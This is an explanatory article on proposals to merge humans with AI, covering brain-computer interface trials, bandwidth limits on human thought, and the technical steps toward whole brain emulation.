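# Merging with Superintelligent AI: How It Might Work, Who Would Gain, and When Humans Would Stay Separate

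## What merging with AI means and who has proposed it

Merging with artificial intelligence (AI) means joining human minds to machines so closely that person and machine are no longer separate agents. Roboticists, novelists and technology executives have proposed this since the 1980s as an answer to what people should do once machines out-think them. Their proposals range from heavy use of a chatbot to the transfer of a whole mind into software. Because all of these are called "merging", someone who agrees to one can easily be taken to have agreed to another.

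Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in the 1960s, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes him at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could also design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

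Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, including death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in its present sense in a 1957 essay. Transhumanists need not expect humans to merge with AI. For example, a drug that doubled the human lifespan would fit the definition without involving AI.

Merger is harder to define, because people already depend heavily on machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), describes a merger as people enhancing themselves until their abilities depend more on the state of the art in technology and AI than on human biology. A chess player who copies every move from a computer plays at the computer's strength and improves only when someone upgrades the program, but the player is still separate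 from the program and can stop using it. So a merger must also make a person's thinking depend on AI so closely that the two are no longer separate agents. A merged human is someone whose abilities come mainly from the AI joined to them, and an unmerged human is a biological person who uses AI, if at all, only as an outside tool.

### Five degrees of closeness

Constant use of AI is the loosest arrangement that might count as merging. Vinge called this route "intelligence amplification" and thought it was well under way in 1993, when he estimated that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. It has gone much further since. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day.

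Constant use of AI leaves the biological human intact, but may make people less capable without it. After some clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Margondai and colleagues are cautious about this result because the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients seen before and after the change differed. They contrast it with a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 older adults that linked technology use in general to a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

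The next form of merger uses a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Existing implants mostly restore lost functions, but under the merger proposals, later ones would add new functions. The brain would stay in place with a device added, and ending the merger would require surgery. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes an "exocortex", an artificial extension that would work with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own regions work with one another. As the biological brain aged and failed, the exocortex could take over its functions one by one, until the person existed only in the device without ever having had to decide to give up the brain.

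In gradual replacement, someone does choose to merge. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagined such an operation in *After Life*. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain of a patient who is awake. The hand scans the top layer of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that reproduces the layer's behaviour. While the patient holds down a button, the program's signals override the tissue's. The patient presses and releases the button until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the idle cells and moves to the next layer. Halfway through, the patient is part tissue and part program. By the end, the skull is empty and the abandoned body dies.

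Uploading reaches the same result without the intermediate stages. A machine scans the brain, and a computer runs a software copy of that person, also called a whole brain emulation. If the copy is good, it keeps the person's memories, habits and character, but nothing biological remains. A faithful upload is still a human mind on different hardware, and it starts to merge with AI only when it is altered. Moravec expected the alterations to follow quickly. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would find ordinary life unbearably slow, so one of its first changes would be to delay the onset of boredom, and after that it would want a larger memory.

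The closest form of merging is absorption into a group mind, in which several minds link so tightly that they think and decide as one. Some 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and cutting them surgically produces what looks like two conscious minds in one head. Sotala and Valpola suggest that connecting two people's brains with a comparable number of links should do the reverse and join them into one mind. They also allow for weaker links, in which minds only exchange information now and then. For example, an economist and a physicist could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. In Moravec's more extreme version, people would come to remember mostly other people's experiences, and the word "identity" would lose its present meaning.

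A closer merger therefore does not always involve a greater loss of biology. Two living brains wired together could form a single mind with every neuron intact, while a person uploaded alone would lose their body but remain an individual.

### Whether the merge has already started

In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the merge "has already started" and was a few years in. As examples, he said that phones control people and tell them what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He expected the merge to be gradual and said it could involve electrodes in the brain, or merely everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

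Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that thinking does not always happen entirely inside the head. Their rule of thumb, which later writers call the parity principle, is that if something outside the head does a job everyone would call thinking if it were done inside the head, it counts as part of the thinking. For example, Tetris players can rotate a falling shape in their imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds. They press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer. If the implant's rotation counts as thinking, they saw no principled reason to deny that the on-screen rotation does too.

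Clark and Chalmers extended the argument from processes to beliefs with two characters. Inga hears of an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything in a notebook, which he consults before going to the same museum. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. Four features make the case convincing. Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

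Phones meet these criteria fairly well. Someone who always carries a map application and follows its directions without question is in roughly the same position as Otto. Feeds meet them poorly, because readers never approved the contents in advance, and a feed that makes a reader angry has influenced the reader from outside, as an advertisement does, without doing any of the reader's thinking. Search engines fall somewhere in between. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet "to fail on multiple counts" except for people who were unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting, a description that now fits more than a small minority.

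Altman's choice of verbs is a bigger problem for him, because he writes that phones "control", feeds "determine" and search engines "decide". In Clark's account, quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, the organism remains the core of an extended mind and, for now, its most active element. If Altman is right that the technology is in charge, he has described something closer to the opposite, a machine process that has people among its parts. The same article calls this human-extended machine cognition.

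Generative AI is a better candidate than anything on his list, because it takes over composing thoughts as well as storing them. Clark has returned to the thesis with generative AI in mind. Margondai and colleagues report that in 2025 Clark, with Smart and Clowes, found a structural convergence between the extended mind and language models that retrieve documents as they answer. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) cites the 1998 paper and one of Clark's from 2025, and argues that a system someone repeatedly reasons with may, under some conditions, take part in that person's cognition.

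Margondai and colleagues think a well-used language model fails the test. Otto does not check his notebook, but a sensible user checks a model, so the model is "consulted, not extended". They add that automatic acceptance is the main way teams of humans and AI go wrong. Together, these points imply that a user who accepts a model's answers without checking is closer to merging with it than one who checks them. Their evidence about overconfident models dates mostly from 2023 to 2025, and checking makes less sense as models become more reliable. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a separate category for work done with these models, "midtended" cognition, which lies between what a person intends from within and what an outside tool extends.

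Other philosophers reject the extended mind approach entirely. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts it with the "embedded" view, which holds that tools support thinking but never become literal parts of the mind. Adams and Aizawa made a related objection in 2001, when they argued that coupling two things does not make one a component of the other.

Even if the extended mind thesis is true, it only partly supports Altman's claim. On that thesis, Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but the notebook was never an agent, so Otto has not merged with anyone. A chatbot is much more like an agent, but a person who talks to one all day can still close the window. The thesis does imply that merging doesn't require surgery. If the mind can extend beyond the skull, then how far a merger has gone depends on how the person relies on the AI and which of the two sets the limits of what they can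 do together. A sufficiently complete dependence on an outside system could then count as a merger.

### From Moravec to Altman

Moravec wrote about intelligent machines both as humanity's successors and as something people could join. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) recounts that in 1987 he described machines that would transcend everything humans know and that humans could take pride in as descendants. Two years later he seemed less content to watch. He wrote in *After Life* that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. He proposed the brain operation so that people could take part.

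In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying humans was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped to conclude that it was also safer, but admitted that he couldn't. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human, because humans evolved as competitive animals. He still thought the best outcome would be for amplified humans to be humanity's successors.

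In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029, that the technology for uploading minds would exist by 2040, and that human and machine intelligence would merge in 2045, a profound transformation he called the "Singularity". He expected most people to merge gradually, through implants that did a growing share of their thinking. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger.

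The 2029 date deserves more confidence than the 2045 date. When Korinek and Stiglitz wrote in 2017, 2029 was a techno-optimist's estimate for human-level AI, and the median expert estimate was around 2040 to 2050. AI has since advanced quickly. Margondai and colleagues found that on tests with checkable answers, models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it within one or two years. The 2045 date also depends on biology. Kurzweil expected tiny robots to scan brains from the inside during the 2020s, and nobody has built them. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting data about the brain, which may grow exponentially, with understanding it, which does not. He also argued that the brain has too little free space for such robots to move around in.

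Since then, the idea has passed from futurists to people who run AI companies. Wright describes Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, as a staunch believer that humans will one day merge with machines. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. In *The Merge*, Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the date of the merge between 2025 and 2075. He thought humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and then has no further use) or work out what a successful merge looks like.

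On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres reads this as an attempt to calm a public worried about layoffs, and contrasts it with the earlier remarks. The statement does conflict with uploading, but it conflicts less with milder forms of merging, because Vinge and Kurzweil expected a merger to begin when tools augmented their users far enough. Altman did not indicate in the statement where augmentation would stop.

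### Two scenarios that may be one

Altman treats merging as survival. He thinks two species that both want to be dominant would come into conflict, and he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Torres thinks merging would be extinction, because uploaded minds would differ so much from biological humans that they would be a new species. A third view is that merging only delays replacement. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) supports this view in *Mind Uploading*, where he writes that to keep up with machines people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". Bioconservatives think people should stay as they are.

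The economists Korinek and Stiglitz consider two possibilities: humans enhance themselves with machines, or artificially intelligent entities develop separately, with their own objectives. They suggest that the two "might differ only in the short run". If people can buy intelligence, the wealthiest will keep buying it, partly for fear that other wealthy people will overtake them. Everyone else will have only the technology that has reached the public domain, and the faster innovation goes, the further that technology will lag behind the newest. Once the gap is wide enough, the enhanced amount to a separate species of artificially intelligent agents. Unenhanced people then face what they would have faced had AI developed separately, including competition for land, energy and other scarce resources.

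This argument takes the position of those left behind. For someone who has merged, the two branches stay different as long as that person survives the merger and still contributes something to the combined mind. If either condition fails, the result is only an AI with a human ancestor. Even for the unmerged, the convergence is not certain. Korinek and Stiglitz say it depends on policy, since governments could equalise access to enhancement, much as some countries treat healthcare as a right. It is therefore an open question whether "merge" and "stay separate" are two futures or one, and the answer may differ between those who merge and those who don't.

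## Linking a living brain to AI

The brain-computer interface is the only physical way to merge that companies are testing in people, mostly people with severe paralysis. Elon Musk and others expect later versions to let healthy people keep pace with AI. Whether they can depends on how much information the device can carry and how quickly the brain can use it.

### From neurons to a computer and back

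Neurons signal one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode right beside a neuron can pick out its individual spikes, whereas one farther away records the combined activity of many cells. Most implants in current trials sit in or near the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In many paralysed people, this area still produces commands, but they no longer reach the muscles.

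Next, decoding turns the recorded activity into something a computer can use. During training, the person tries to move a hand or say a particular word, and software learns which patterns of spikes go with which attempt. When a similar pattern appears later, the software estimates what the person is attempting. Speech decoders also use the statistics of language to choose between words that sound alike.

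The computer then receives the result as a command. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reports that Apple devices can recognise an implant over Bluetooth as its own class of input device, so a decoded intention arrives much as a keystroke would. An implant used this way replaces a keyboard or mouse, so any AI model running on the computer is as separate from the user as it is from someone who types.

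Electrodes can also send information into the brain, using small currents that make neurons fire. Live in the Future, a technology site, describes a study in which researchers delivered 168 million pulses to the part of the cortex that handles touch in five people, over a combined 27 years, with no serious adverse events. The resulting sensations have helped people control robotic arms, but producing them is still far from transferring a thought.

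Writing information into a brain is harder than reading it out because a decoder can manage with a rough sample. If some electrodes fail, others still carry part of the signal, and the user can see a wrong word on the screen and correct it. Stimulation has to create the right activity, but the current from one electrode excites many neighbouring cells that might not normally fire together. Brains also don't share a common format. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex into another person's. The pattern would have to fit the second person's hands, muscles, senses and past experience. Jiang concludes that stimulation may speed up practice but can't replace it, and leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to write than skills.

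Efforts to restore sight show how hard it can be to send information into the nervous system. In some forms of blindness, the eye's light-sensitive cells die but the optic nerve survives, so engineers have placed electrodes in the eye to stimulate the remaining cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister wrote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that after decades of this work, every recipient was still legally blind. They suggested that a computer could describe the scene aloud instead.

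### What each route has achieved

The best-documented performance comes from an academic trial called BrainGate2. Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023 a surgeon placed four small arrays, with a total of 256 electrodes, in a region of Harrell's brain that coordinates speech. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present. He produced close to two million words at an average of 56 words per minute. In controlled tests with a 125,000-word vocabulary, the system got over 99% of words right, and Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct.

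Neuralink, Musk's company, uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the cortex through an opening in the skull. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes. In January 2026 the company had 21 participants, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relayed the company's figures on their performance. By its count, several had moved a cursor faster than the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of a hand on a mouse, and some typed 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. On 25 November the company, which by then counted more than 30 participants, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved what it called the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that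 Neuralink had not said how many people would take part or how long the trial would run.

About a month after surgery, 85% of the implant's threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had moved out of position, according to Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported in 2024 that, by Musk's estimate, only about 400 of the second patient's 1,024 electrodes were giving signals. Both patients could still control a computer. Neuralink later submitted results from its first three patients to *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*.

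The older BrainGate trial shows the medical risk more fully. Massachusetts General Hospital counted 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, among 14 participants. None of the 68 forced anyone to have the device removed or leave the trial. Eight people used the system for more than two years. This is a good record for people who cannot otherwise move or speak, though a healthy person would weigh the risk differently.

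Synchron's implant can be placed without opening the skull. Doctors thread a mesh tube through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, where its 16 electrodes record through the vessel wall. The signal is coarser, but the procedure resembles routine stent placement. One recipient, Mark Jackson, has opened apps and written text on an iPad without using his hands, voice or eyes. Ten people have received the first version, and one has had it for over five years. On 12 November 2026 the company paused enrolment in its trial of the second version because of problems with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that the company had found no safety problem and the FDA had not asked for the pause.

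Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, plans to combine ultrasound with gene therapy. The general idea is to alter neurons so that they respond to sound waves or change the returning echoes, which would let a device work without wires in the brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises "much higher bandwidth" but gives no channel count, data rate or experimental result.

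Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, a cap containing magnetic coils would use them to read and stimulate neurons. Ray Kurzweil joined the company in September 2026 as a product and vision adviser. Subsense had so far experimented on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

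| Route | Way into the brain | Electrodes | Fastest reported use by patients | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrays in the cortex (BrainGate2) | Surgery through the skull | 256 | 56 words per minute | Long-term home use in a trial |
| Threads in the cortex (Neuralink) | Surgery through the skull | 1,024 | Over 10 bits per second with a cursor; 40 words per minute | More than 30 people; pivotal trial approved |
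| Mesh in a blood vessel (Synchron) | Catheter through a vein | 16 | Roughly 1 to 2 bits per second, implied by a competitor | 10 people with first version; enrolment paused for second |
| Ultrasound and gene therapy (Merge Labs) | No wires in brain tissue | None | None | Research |
| Nanoparticles (Subsense) | Inhaled through the nose | None | None | Experiments on mice |

The figure for Synchron comes indirectly from its rival Paradromics, which reported more than 200 bits per second for its own implant and called this 100 to 200 times Synchron's performance. Paradromics ran that benchmark before it had implanted a device in a patient. The benchmark measured how much information the hardware could extract, so the result isn't comparable with how fast a person can communicate. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant had used the implant to speak in real time,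 choosing her own words.

Cursor rates and typing rates also measure different things. A cursor test usually counts how many equally likely targets the user could have clicked, whereas most letters in an English sentence are easy to predict and so carry less information. At one bit per letter, the figure Zheng and Meister use, Harrell's 56 words per minute come to just under 5 bits per second. He communicates faster through 256 electrodes than Neuralink's typists do through 1,024. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the electrodes' location and what the person is trying to do matter at least as much as the number of electrodes.

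### What founders promise

So far, patients have used implants to do things most people do with their hands and voices. But in 2024 Musk said his goal was for someone like Stephen Hawking to communicate faster than a speed typist or auctioneer. Harrell has reached about half the speed of an expert typist. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute in its speech trial, which would be close to the speed of ordinary conversation.

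In January 2026 Musk also promised a device with three times the capability later that year, and said that a vision implant called Blindsight was ready for human trials once regulators agreed. Its first images would resemble early Atari graphics, and the eventual goal is to surpass natural sight. Neuralink planned high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026. In The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients*, Carolina Aguilar of INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, a competitor, interpreted "high-volume" as hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands.

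At the Subsense event, Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, and described external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Musk has made the same argument for years. He said Neuralink's purpose was to let people live in symbiosis with AI and that the obstacle was bandwidth: "You just can’t communicate through your fingers." If bandwidth is the obstacle, a better link should make people much more capable, but Zheng and Meister think it isn't.

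### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million. Zheng and Meister used bits to compare human activities. For each activity, they asked how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the result.

Typing is their main example. An expert types 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second, and an average word has about 5 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information. The rate is therefore:

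2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The typist relies on the predictability of English and slows down sharply when the letters are random.

To check whether people are limited by slow fingers rather than slow thinking, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A competitor studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second, and took a little longer to turn the faces. If hands were the main limit, studying should take much less time than turning, but competitors usually divide their time about evenly between the two.

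Rates for other activities vary more widely. People memorise strings of ones and zeros at about 5 bits per second, play the video game StarCraft professionally at 10, and memorise a shuffled deck of cards at 18. Speech averages 39 across 17 languages, and reading English runs at 28 to 45. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some ordinary activities run several times faster. By comparison, the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times more than a person acts on.

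Zheng and Meister call the belief behind Neuralink "the Musk illusion". People think one thought at a time, but because they could think any one of about a thousand in the next second, all of them seem to be present at once, waiting to get out. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes were used, and that a telephone would work just as well.

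### Whether a faster link would help

A book of 500,000 characters, or about 100,000 words, contains 500,000 bits at 1 bit per character. At 10 bits per second, it would take nearly 14 hours to transmit, which is how long an expert typist would need to type it. Reading it would take three to five hours at the rates in Zheng and Meister's survey. A home internet connection running at 100 million bits per second could deliver the same information in five thousandths of a second.

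An implant that carried text into the brain as fast as a fast data connection would save a reader almost no time, because the eyes already deliver words faster than anyone can follow them. To save the hours spent reading, the implant would have to put a book's contents directly into memory, and nobody knows how to do that. Someone who types at 40 words per minute would gain more from an implant that sent words out, but could get most of that gain by dictating.

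Another option is to leave the book in the computer and ask about it. A question needs few bits because both sides already share a great deal of background. Jiang makes this point about conversation, where a short sentence can call up a large body of shared knowledge. Similarly, a person can set off an enormous amount of machine work with one typed instruction. A merger that consists of depending on AI therefore doesn't need a fast link, and a fast link wouldn't ensure that the human contributed much to the joint work.

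Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits per second but still defends high-capacity implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares decoding to photographing a car's number plate. The number takes few bits to send, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read it. Similarly, a device may need to record from thousands of neurons to identify which of a few words a person intends. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but those implants would not make a person's decisions any faster.

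Angle's other reply concerns experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a picture of a cat and the right hoop for a dog. Each decision requires only one bit, so a paralysed player could say "left" or "right" and let a robot throw. The score might be the same, but the player would lose the experience of throwing, the feedback from the body and most of the fun. A fast two-way link could matter a great deal to someone who wanted a robotic body to feel like their own. That would be a reason to merge for the experience, whereas Musk's reason was to keep up with AI.

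The estimate also leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei pointed out in The New York Times (2024) that it excludes the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He still found the case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memory. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist undetected.

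If there is such a stream, a decoder that read it with enough electrodes could pick up words that someone had considered and rejected, or emotions they had not noticed. This is one reason lawmakers have taken an interest in neural data. Jiang argues that a decoded word becomes communication only when the person recognises and approves it. Approval takes attention, so its speed is limited too. The system could skip approval and let software act on its best guess, but then the software would be making more of the decisions.

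A closer link might avoid the limit of 10 bits per second, which describes a whole person acting on the world. The brain's own regions exchange far more than that. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. A machine that worked as another brain region, like the exocortex that Sotala and Valpola imagined, would not have to pass everything through conscious choice. But the 200 million or more fibres between the brain's two halves outnumber the electrodes on Neuralink's implant by about 200,000 to one. Closing that gap would take nearly 18 doublings of the number of electrodes, which would also have to send signals into the brain as well as record them. Even then, the brain might still do one thing at a time, a habit that Zheng and Meister think it inherited from early animals that had only one body to steer.

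### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants were an unlikely route to superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline. People with severe disabilities may accept those risks, but a healthy person would need a large benefit, and Bostrom expected enhancement to be much harder than therapy. He also argued that most of what an implant could offer was already available through a screen and keyboard. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain uses large areas to interpret them, so extra data would help little unless those areas improved too.

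Results since then have weakened the medical part of the argument. Harrell's implant worked at home for nearly two years, and BrainGate's safety record is better than a list of surgical dangers would suggest. Live in the Future reports that China has approved an eight-electrode implant from the company Neuracle for commercial use. Displaced electrodes did prove to be a problem for Neuralink's first patient, and Synchron's faulty lead shows that hardware can fail even without open surgery. If automated surgery becomes cheap and routine, the risk could fall far enough for some healthy people to accept it.

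Decoders have also improved a great deal. Bostrom stressed that each brain represents ideas in its own way, which makes it hard to transfer thoughts between brains. AI can now learn one person's brain patterns well enough to recover the words they are trying to say. This solves part of the translation problem for speech, where the person knows which words they meant and can help train the software, but it doesn't solve the problem of putting an idea into someone else's head.

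The evidence still supports Bostrom's view on enhancement. The fastest users of implant-controlled cursors have slightly exceeded the usual speed range for a mouse, which is remarkable for people who cannot move their hands but would be a small gain for anyone who can. No implant described here has given its user better memory or reasoning than a healthy person has, while AI that needs no surgery has advanced much further.

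Bostrom argues that to make full use of a fast link, a person would need upgrades to nearly all the brain areas that interpret information. A device that did the work of all those areas would itself be an AI with human-level intelligence, and it could run just as well outside the skull. Someone who mainly wanted greater intelligence would then have no reason to keep the biological part, but someone who also wanted to remain the same person would, unless the brain's own functions could move into the machine too.

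## Moving a mind into software

Uploading would copy the brain's functions into a machine. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of biological detail. Uploading requires an emulation. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of her brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

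Anyone with enough of a person's writing can already build a rough simulation of that person, but nobody has built a full emulation of any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons.

### From a preserved brain to a running program

Every current method that can map all of a brain's synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, works on dead tissue. Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) also mentions freezing brains in liquid nitrogen. Researchers don't yet know what preservation has to keep. Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* describes a 2026 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, yet the memories survived.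 The brain may store memories with a lot of redundancy, so uploading could tolerate more errors. Or memories may depend partly on something other than synapses, in which case even a perfect wiring diagram would miss part of them.

The next stage is scanning. Electron microscopes can image a brain after a machine has cut it into slices about 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that this would take about 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain and 190,000 for a human one. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to around 20 times its original width, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. It also lets researchers label particular proteins, most of which electron microscopes can't distinguish. The memo's estimate for a human brain falls to 16,000 microscope-years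 if engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with much faster optics. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Existing compression could shrink that to roughly 20 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

Software then reconstructs the wiring by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has split one neuron or fused two. Correcting one mouse neuron can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the map another $7–21 billion. AI has since improved this stage more than any other. PATHFINDER, a Google system from 2025, sped up correction 84-fold on high-quality images. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, once found brain emulation absurd,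 but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he sees a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't directly show how strongly one affects the next. Measuring that requires recordings from living brains, which are scarce. The best simultaneous recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's neurons, and one million of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Recording more is hard because light doesn't reach far into a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then using that knowledge to fill in the missing values for larger ones. Holler and colleagues gave this approach some support in 2021, when they found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in part of the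 mouse cortex.

The rules by which synapses change are harder to find. Most models leave them out and so can't form new memories. To learn the rules directly, researchers would have to watch the same synapses for hours or days, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. According to the memo, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An upload with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first, then drift away from the original person's character and, in the memo's worst case, end up "effectively drunk or insane".

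To run the model, a computer has to keep the state of every synapse in memory. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, a type widely used for AI. Renting 20,000 of them would cost about $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Moravec's upload, which thought a thousand times faster than a brain, would need a very different kind of computer or a much simpler model.

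Researchers would then have to check the copy against the original. With animals, they can compare a model's predictions with recordings they didn't use to build it, or switch off the same neurons in the model and in a living animal and compare the effects. ZAPBench, a test built on zebrafish recordings, gives a model 10 seconds of brain activity and scores its predictions for the next 30. With a person, the scan would already have destroyed the original brain, so researchers would have to rely on recordings and tests from before the person died, and on people who knew them.

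Physics might also limit how accurate the copy can be. Quantum mechanics rules out exactly copying an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depend on detail that fine, no scan could capture everything needed to predict them. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, treats whether they do as an unsolved scientific question. Current plans for emulation depend on much coarser detail being enough.

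### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

Moravec's robot surgeon would replace the brain piece by piece instead of copying it all at once, and the patient could use a button to test each artificial piece before it became permanent. This would allow far better checking than uploading a dead brain, although philosophers disagree about whether the patient would survive either procedure.

The other stages would be harder. The surgeon would have to learn what living tissue does without destroying it. Today's imaging methods either blur anything smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre or reach only about a millimetre deep. Each artificial neuron would need thousands of working connections to its neighbours and would have to keep learning as the old cell did. Replacing 86 billion neurons in one year would mean replacing about 2,700 every second.

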